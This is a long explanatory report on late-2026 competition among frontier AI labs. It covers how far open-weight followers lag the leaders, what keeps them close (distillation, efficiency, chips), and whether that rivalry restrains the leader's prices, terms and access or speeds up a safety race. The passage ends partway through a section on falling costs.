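# Competition among frontier AI labs: do close rivals restrain the leader or speed up a dangerous race?

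## The two arguments and the companies they are about

Frontier AI labs are the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and a larger group of developers, many of them Chinese, follows some months behind. Many of the followers publish their models for anyone to download. People in the industry and in government disagree about the effects of such close competition. One argument is that close followers restrain the leader, because a company that overcharges or abuses its position will lose its customers to them. The other is that the same followers push every company to release systems before it knows they are safe.

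A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability then known. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Its capabilities depend on its weights (also called parameters), the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed partner's. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Its licence lets users modify and redistribute it, even commercially, within an acceptable-use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Customers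 can rent Ergo from Amazon's cloud or download it and run it elsewhere, but they can only rent Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is closed. OpenAI and Google sell closed models and have also published smaller open ones.

### Who leads and who follows

The companies' order depends on the measure used. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models from all the main developers, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led it in late November with 65 points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a score of 47 for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and lists Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi among the other Chinese followers. OpenAI, Google and Meta rank between Anthropic and Moonshot. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI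 has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in mid-November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

Users rank the models differently. On Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, Google held the top three places in the last week of November and Claude Fable 5.2 came eighth, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The best Chinese model was 22nd but only 39 rating points behind first place, which means voters would prefer the top Google model's answer about 56 times in 100. The gap is much larger on hard scientific work. In October, Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on one coding test but scored 34% on a set of research tasks where OpenAI's best model scored 63%.

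*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the lag at about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro and six for Ergo. This estimate compares only public models, but the leader is whoever has the most capable system, released or not. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### The arguments, step by step

The restraint argument has four steps:

1. Followers are close. Within months of each advance by the leader, somebody else offers a system that does most of the same work.
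2. Customers can move to that system, or run a downloadable model themselves. This option is exit.
3. The leader knows it, and expects that abuse would cost it customers.
4. Therefore the leader cannot overcharge, dictate terms or seize power.

The acceleration argument begins from the same fact:

1. Followers are close. A lab that stops for a few months may lose its place.
2. Safety work costs time. Testing delays a release, and some safeguards make the product slower or less useful.
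3. Being first pays, in customers, in investment and perhaps in lasting influence.
4. Therefore each lab cuts its safety work, and each cut gives the others a reason to make their own. The usual name for this spiral is a race to the bottom.

The two conclusions are about different things, so both can be correct, as they would be in a market with a dozen cheap, interchangeable and badly tested systems.

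The arguments may also concern different followers. A bank that wants to escape a price rise can often switch to a model that matches what the leader sold last summer. A lab deciding whether to delay a release for two weeks has to consider any rival that could overtake it in that time, including with systems nobody outside the rival company has seen. Moonshot and Amazon may therefore provide much of the restraint on the leader, while most of the pressure to rush comes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic competing with one another. If so, a policy that affects only open-weight models would change the restraint more than the pressure to rush.

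Each argument has a step that looks weaker than the rest. In the restraint argument it is the last step, which goes from a claim about customers to a claim about power. Customers can influence a company by threatening to leave if the company wants their revenue. It is much less clear why that threat would stop a company, or a government behind it, that no longer needs them. In the acceleration argument, the doubtful step is the claim that a lab benefits from being first. How much it benefits depends on what an unsafe system would do to the lab that released it, and a lab that expects to be harmed in the catastrophe has a reason to be careful even when it is losing the race.

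### Three kinds of power

A leading lab might abuse its power in at least three ways, and a rival that prevents one may do nothing to prevent another.

The most ordinary kind of power is over prices and terms: what the lab charges, what it does with customers' data, and what uses it forbids. An adequate substitute limits this power, even if it is months old, as long as customers can easily switch to it.

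Power over access is the ability to decide who can use a system. OpenAI offers its security model GPT-6 Cyber only to customers it has approved, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports; in testing, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. A government can also make use of a lab's control over access. In June 2026, a US export-control order restricted access to two Anthropic models by users' nationality. Anthropic could not practically apply this rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web. The company objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability at issue.

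That objection applies the restraint argument to a government. The order could not remove a capability that other suppliers still sold, and customers who had lost the two models could switch to one of those suppliers. No company can switch off a model that customers have downloaded to their own machines. But if a follower published a model as good as GPT-6 Cyber at finding flaws, OpenAI's vetting would no longer keep that capability from attackers. They could get the published model, as could the security teams OpenAI had turned away.

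The third kind is political or military power, which means using an AI system to dominate a government, a population or another state. In the extreme case, one actor gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others. The option of switching to a rival company offers little protection here, because the people being dominated are not customers. If anything checks such power, it is another actor with a comparable system and the chips to run it at scale, and downloadable weights provide only the system.

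### From OpenAI's founding to Bostrom's objection

The idea that many AI systems would check one another is older than the products. OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit whose research should leave AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement that day with the phrase ending "as is possible safely", but the version on OpenAI's site no longer includes "safely". Elon Musk, one of the founders, explained the reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy. He said one school of thought favoured a small number of AIs and another favoured many, and "we think probably many is good." *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account in which the founders settled the question over dinner, concluding that numerous competing systems would act as checks and balances, much as people band together against a wrongdoer.

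An early reply, Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?*, compared the plan to ending one country's monopoly on atomic weapons by mailing every household instructions for building them. The analogy holds only if AI, like a bomb, is useful mainly for attack, which Musk's side denied.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), separated two problems. The control problem is how to make an advanced system do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good. Bostrom argued that if developers share their code and science, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them are close to the lead at the same time.

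That is bad news for the control problem. Suppose a finished system needs six more months of work before it is safe. A developer with a long lead can take the time, but one with close rivals may lose its lead to a less careful developer if it waits. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be willing to go ahead without the safety work. A long lead also matters if safety reduces performance, because only a developer far ahead of its rivals could accept a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

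On the political problem, Bostrom granted Musk's point that a close race makes it less likely that one developer will capture the benefits for itself. He doubted that it would also keep the machines in check. Systems built from shared code could share a flaw, and several AIs could balance one another without caring about people. He observed that the existence of many competing modern humans did little for the other hominid species. He also thought that a world with more independent powers would find it harder to agree on limits to dangerous technology. He tentatively concluded that, if one cares most about avoiding human extinction or a comparable disaster, a closer race makes both problems worse overall.

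Bostrom wrote before there was any evidence, and his subject was openness in research, which is only one of the things that keep rivals close. Even so, his paper contains most of the acceleration argument and a fair account of the drawbacks of acting on it. OpenAI's leading models are now closed, though in June 2026 the company still wrote that the safer future is one "where power is broadly distributed".

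### The dispute of July 2026

The old question became political in the summer of 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Some US officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 27 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August.

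The signatories make almost the whole argument that rivalry restrains prices and terms. They write that open weights create rivalry among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications, which drives down costs. Customers who can run a model themselves avoid dependence on one provider and keep control of their data. The signatories add that a few closed models would be a few points of failure, controlled by a few companies. They therefore ask policymakers to focus on "keeping the frontier plural" by avoiding premature restrictions on open models. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer cannot recall published weights or easily trace modified copies. They answer that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that more faults will be found if many outsiders can examine a model. They base this answer largely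 on the record of open-source software, where someone can usually repair a fault once it is found. But a correction to a published model does not reach the copies that people have already downloaded and altered.

Anthropic did not sign, and three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He feared that in biology it would favour attackers, because an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years. He said that testing should settle whether open models are riskier.

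Instead of a ban, Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips going to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He said distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, so the measures on chips and distillation would lengthen the lag that the restraint argument depends on. Mandatory testing would not change the lag, but it addresses the acceleration argument because no lab could gain by skipping tests that every lab must run.

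The two sides disagree less about distillation than they appear to. The signatories defend it as a normal technique but accept targeted legal action against unlawful extraction, and Amodei endorsed that wording.

Neither document sets out the acceleration argument. Amodei's stated fears were that authoritarian states would have superior AI and that powerful models would be misused or misaligned. They did not include a dangerous race among American labs. That worry became public a day later, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a call for the means to deliberately slow AI development.

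Both sides have obvious financial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out two days before the letter that closed-model labs stand to gain from stricter scrutiny of open models. Critics such as the White House adviser David Sacks warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules effectively shut out competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been his aim. He did not discuss how a crackdown on distillation would also protect them.

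The signatories have at least as much at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, no matter who made it. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Uber, DoorDash and Zoom, which also signed, buy AI or build on it, and gain when it gets cheaper. Bostrom had described nine years earlier how a firm can profit from giving software away if it owns something that the software makes more valuable. Ergo fits this description because Amazon gives away the weights and sells the use of the model on its own cloud, running on its own chips.

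OpenAI has interests on both sides, and its conduct in July reflected them. On 22 July Axios described it as aligned with Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but stopped short of opposing a ban, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Google had both signed the letter by the end of that weekend.

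Some supporters of open models have no model or chip to sell. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify open weights far more freely than a closed service.

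## How far behind the followers are, and what keeps them close

Both arguments start from the claim that followers are close behind the leader. Estimates from 2026 put the lag at two to ten months. They differ partly because followers are closer on some kinds of work than on others, but much of the difference comes from the choice of tests and the rules for counting the lag.

### Turning test scores into months

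A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score a model. No single benchmark can track the distance between leaders and followers for long. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging every model on one benchmark, because each suits the models of a particular period. Nearly every good model now scores close to the maximum on a test from 2023, so leaders and followers look alike. On a hard test from 2026, the models of 2023 would all score near zero. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into one capability scale.

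The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, borrows its scale from school examinations. In item response theory, each student has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

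p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. In spring 2026, the results came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI converts the capabilities to points, so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

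To convert a gap in points into months, one finds when the leading models first reached the follower's score. The research group Epoch AI does this for each day, using its own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It takes the best open-weight model available that day and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date is the day's lag. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months and an average gap of about 7 points since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

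The estimated lag depends heavily on the phrase "not significantly better." Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch repeatedly resamples its data and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best estimate must be strictly higher, the lag rises from four months to six. Points also do not convert to months at a fixed rate. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

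CAISI's figures are higher. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro three months behind, but that figure depends on the date of measurement. The model was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because a follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release. Comparing models on their release days avoids this effect, and on that basis Raschka finds no steady trend: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and in 2026 Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 175.

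These estimates compare open-weight models with the closed frontier as a whole. The leading labs are much closer to one another. In late October, Anthropic's best model and OpenAI's were one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index.

### The lag in hacking ability

Government testers have examined cyber capability more closely than any other. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in most of its 2025 tests. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it used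 few networks. A model with adequate hacking skills may also stall on these attacks because it cannot keep a long plan going.

A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its cyber capability, which did not estimate its lag in months. One test simulated a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the full attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the most capable American models averaged step 28.5. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable models managed to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

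In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months. Epoch had measured only cyber capability, though Tom's Hardware later described the result as a gap in general intelligence. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their figures do not establish that the cyber lag grew between July and October. AISI had warned that it might grow, because the open-weight models it tested matched closed models from February or earlier, and two closed models had made unusually large advances in April.

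### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Follower | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight model, average since 2023 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model, average since January | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
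| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |

The largest cause of disagreement is probably whether the test questions are public. In one analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models were about four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show the same pattern in programming. On a public test of software repairs, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%.

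Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, sometimes with their answers, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until its scores on well-known tests improve. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers plausibly do more of this than closed ones, so it warns that its four-month figure may be too low. The smaller lag may still be right for a customer whose work resembles a popular benchmark, but the private tests are a better guide for work that resembles no benchmark.

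The measured gap depends on which tests are chosen, even when nobody cheats. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro was level with models two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its list of tests before it saw any results, found V4 Pro eight months behind. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in its index and moved 60% of the weight to private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12, although the models had not changed. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* points out that the gap was 26 points for anyone who wanted to download a model that day, because Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

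Trends are even less reliable than single estimates. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a line through the older Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would close on 3 December. Dborin then repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, where the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. The flat line was the better forecast, because on 3 December Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

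A remaining difficulty is elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' results and says it probably underrates them slightly. Companies that rent out open models can also introduce faults that lower the models' scores when testers use their services. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce a score the developer had published. For the closed models, it obtained versions with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide their abilities. Poor elicitation can explain some of the gap on private tests, but it seems unlikely to explain a difference of 34 percentage points.

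Open-weight followers probably trail the public frontier by three to six months on familiar tasks and by perhaps eight on unfamiliar ones. Whether that is close enough to give customers a real alternative depends on the work they need done, because the lag stops mattering to a customer with a fixed task once a cheaper model can do it. The research firm RedMonk argues that a model only has to be good enough. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, RedMonk takes the closed models of November 2025 as one such threshold and judges that open-weight models had reached it by April 2026, or July at the latest.

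### What lets followers catch up

Followers can often read about methods that the leader had to discover. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, but rivals could see from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek took 130 days to match o1 with R1, then published R1's weights and a description of its training, so the next follower had less to work out. Followers also make their own discoveries. Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

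Reaching a given level of performance also takes less computation over time. In the data that accompany its May estimate, Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within 2 points of it, with under a tenth of the computation. Some of that saving may reflect tuning to public tests. Epoch has also found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. But more efficient training also helps the leader, which can use its larger budget to go further. The trend therefore helps explain how followers reach last year's level, but does much less to explain why they would ever catch up.

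Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most disputed way for followers to keep up. The outputs serve as worked examples that followers would otherwise have to get from experts or expensive trial and error. Records of the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful because they show how it reached an answer. Closed labs increasingly hide these records.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's performance and credits original changes to the model's architecture. The number of exchanges does not measure how much distillation improved a model.

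Better evidence comes from what happened when the labs improved their defences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from November, says Z.ai missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, which one person familiar with the matter blamed partly on safeguards against distillation. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* adds that Moonshot turned to the outputs of Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to obtain. It also mentions a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, which concluded that Chinese developers train on the answers of American models. The reports about Z.ai and Moonshot rely on anonymous sources. If they are right, distillation contributed meaningfully to Chinese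 labs' progress, though the missed date alone doesn't show how much of the delay came from the safeguards rather than Z.ai's other problems.

Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights, so according to @IT the labs complain that distillation breaks their terms of service. Whatever the law, a follower can only distill a model that it can query, so it cannot learn this way from one that the leader keeps to itself.

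### What could leave them further behind

Followers need computing power to train models, and Chinese followers are losing access to it. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. GSMinfo puts the threshold at the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a cluster of that size would need about seven months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5, a model from January, and correspondingly longer to train a larger successor.

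Moonshot depends heavily on rented overseas chips. According to The Business Times, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses access to all those chips, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Because a follower's lag grows daily between releases, doubling the interval would add three months to Moonshot's average lag even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as the last. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, but their chips are much weaker. Nvidia's Rubin R200 moves data to and from memory about five times as fast as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, according to Tom's Hardware. The article suggests that the general lag could grow to nine months, a plausible guess for Chinese followers, though it gives no method for the estimate. The rule does not affect Amazon, whose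 Ergo is further behind for other reasons.

Data may also favour the leaders. A lab with many paying customers learns what they ask for and where its models fail, and it can commission training tasks that never appear in public. A follower without those customers has more reason to practise on published benchmarks. That would explain why the gap in test results is small on public questions and larger on private ones, though deliberate tuning to the tests could also explain it.

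Some developers have also stopped publishing the weights of their best models. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but kept its later Muse Spark closed. Alibaba published a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 under a permissive licence, but it restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version and offers Qwen 4 only through its own service. Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for K2. According to @IT's summary of a RedMonk analysis, developers wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and their reasons have shifted from safety reviews to business. Open models are expensive to train, and many of their developers have no clear way to earn the money back.

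Some developers have stopped releasing their models' weights, but OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025, and Amazon has followed with Ergo. A follower that closes its model still competes, since customers can buy access to it. But customers can't run the model themselves, and other developers can't study its weights or build on them.

### The models that outsiders cannot test

The lags given so far are all between models that outsiders could test, usually ones on general sale. Epoch AI leaves out models without enough public results, and notes that leading labs sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Leaving out such systems can make followers look much closer than they are. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, captured 57% of the goals in a benchmark of software exploitation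 in CAISI's July tests, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for the open-weight GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was 36 percentage points behind Mythos Preview but only 20 behind GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy. CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, but outsiders have no scores for models that never leave the lab.

Such a model can also widen the lead while it remains secret, because the lab can use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. METR, which independently evaluates frontier models, obtained internal data from Anthropic to study this effect. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted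 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. The redaction also suggests that Anthropic thinks rivals would catch up faster if they knew more about its methods.

If only the leader speeds up, the followers fall further behind. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and both sides gain 2 points a month, so the followers stay four months behind. If only the leader's pace then doubles to 4 points a month, the gap grows by 2 points a month and reaches 8 + (6 × 2) = 20 points after six months. At their own pace, the followers would need another ten months to reach the level the leader has by then.

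The usual measurements would miss most of this. After six months the followers have gained 12 points, reaching a level the leader passed one month after it sped up. The standard method counts back to that date and gives a lag of five months, not ten. If the leader also began holding back each new model for three months, its best public model would be only 8 points ahead, the same as at the start, and the followers would appear to be two months behind.

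The example's weak point is its assumption that only the leader speeds up. METR studied Anthropic and not Moonshot or Z.ai, and followers can also use AI in their research, including models they rent from the leading labs. How much they gain depends on how good those models are and how much computing power they have for experiments. They gain less if a leader keeps its best research model to itself, and the chip rules restrict their computing power.

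## Prices, terms and access when customers can go elsewhere

A follower limits what the leader can charge only for work that the follower's model can do. Suppose the leader's answer is worth 10 to a customer and the follower's is worth 8. If the follower sells at its cost of 1, buying from it leaves the customer 8 − 1 = 7 better off. To match that, the leader can charge at most 10 − 7 = 3, which is the follower's price of 1 plus the 2 of extra value in the leader's answer. If the follower's model cannot do the task, the leader can charge up to 10.

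A shorter lag lowers the cap on the leader's price. If the rival's answer improves to a value of 9, the leader can charge only 2. Switching costs raise the cap. In the original example, a company that would spend the equivalent of 2 per answer on rewriting and retesting its software in order to switch will stay with the leader at prices up to 5.

Customers with easy tasks can also protect customers with hard ones from high prices, if the leader charges everyone the same. Suppose customers bring 100 tasks that the rival can do and 20 that it cannot, and ignore the leader's running costs. The leader earns 360 by selling all 120 answers at a price of 3, but only 200 by selling just the 20 hard ones at a price of 10. With 60 hard tasks, the leader earns more at the higher price, 600 against 480, and gives up the easy work.

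Labs sell several models at different prices. Anthropic charged twice as much for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, as for its Opus models, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes an analysis of how such a lab should respond to a cheap open rival like DeepSeek. In that analysis, customers with low-value work move to the open model and those with high-value work stay. The closed lab does best by cutting prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their work between suppliers. Customers with the highest-value work therefore gain least from the rival.

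### Contestable markets

A seller may keep its prices low even without a rival if one could appear quickly. The economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed this idea in 1982 as the theory of contestable markets. If a monopolist charges more than its costs, a newcomer can enter, undercut it, take the profit and leave as soon as the monopolist cuts its price. Knowing this, the monopolist keeps its price near cost from the start.

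The theory requires that the newcomer have no sunk costs, which are costs it can't recover if it leaves. An airline that abandons a route can use the plane elsewhere, but a lab that abandons a model can't recover what it spent on training. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* puts that spending in the billions of dollars for a new frontier model. Suppose a newcomer would have to spend $2 billion on training and could earn $3 billion, after running costs, at the leader's present prices. The leader has already paid for its own training, so it can respond by cutting its price to the cost of running the model. The newcomer would then recover none of its $2 billion. If it expects this response, it stays out, and the leader can keep its prices high. The leader also has time to respond, because training takes months and it can change its prices in a day.

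Hosting a downloaded model comes much closer to the theory. The host pays nothing for training and rents chips by the hour. If the business fails, it can stop renting them and loses only some engineering work and whatever it spent on finding customers. Alderson writes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that dozens of companies host open-weight models, generally at less than a tenth of the frontier labs' price per token. (A token is the unit in which labs measure and sell text, usually a short word or part of a longer one.) If one host raises its price, customers can buy the same model from another. This competition makes it reasonable to assume, as in the example, that the rival sells at cost.

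But competition among hosts doesn't improve the model they sell. They depend on a developer to pay for training and then give away the weights. If developers stopped publishing weights, the existing models would stay cheap, but an answer from the leader's next model might be worth 12, and one from the model after that 15, while the hosts' answer was still worth 8. The cap would rise from 3 to 5 and then to 8.

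Alderson acknowledges that training violates the theory's condition, but argues that the option of switching still holds prices down. He expects that if the frontier labs raised prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of people would move to open models, especially for less demanding work. His comparison of open models to generic drugs is too favourable in one respect, because a generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original, while an open model is usually weaker.

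### What customers buy

In June 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Fable was a much stronger model, so part of the fourteenfold price difference reflects quality. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared models with similar test scores and found that the open ones were still about 90% cheaper.

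Most customers nevertheless paid for closed models in 2025. The best records come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different suppliers. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied its traffic from May to September 2025 and found that closed models processed nearly 80% of the tokens and collected about 96% of the revenue, according to MIT Sloan. Nagle writes in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average.

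Open models have since gained ground. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, found that open models' share of tokens had reached about a third by late 2025. Chinese open models processed as little as 1.2% of tokens in one week of late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Usage jumped when developers released strong models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and stayed higher afterwards, which suggests that customers were using them for real work and not just trying them out. Gordon reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in one week of June 2026 were all Chinese. A more recent count by the investor Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts open models' share of tokens at 69.1%.

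If closed models still cost six times as much per token, they would account for about 73% of the spending with only 30.9% of the tokens. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models. Nagle points out that it attracts customers who want to switch between models and are therefore more willing than most to use open ones. On the other hand, its records leave out open models that companies download and run on their own machines.

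It is unclear why so many customers passed up a 90% discount. Nagle and Yue think many are overpaying, and MIT Sloan estimates that they could save 70%. But models with equal test scores may not perform equally well at work, since open models do worse on private tests than on public ones. Customers also pay for things benchmarks don't measure, such as the service guarantees and legally binding confidentiality commitments that Alderson mentions, which a large lab can offer more credibly than a small host. Habit and switching costs may matter too. Demirer and colleagues found that a growing number of firms used several models but most still did the bulk of their work with one, so trying a second model seldom led to lasting use of both.

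A customer who pays 10 for a closed model when an open one costs 1 either values the closed model's advantages, including the trouble saved by not switching, at 9 or more, or is making a mistake. If most customers have good reasons to stay, the leader could charge them much more than its rivals do without losing them, so rivals constrain it less than one would expect from their list prices.

### Competition or falling costs?

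*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026 journal version) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Prices were falling quickly before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, which offered strong performance at a small fraction of the usual price. According to Toulouse School of Economics, the price of matching GPT-4 fell by about 90% in the 16 months after that model's release in March 2023.

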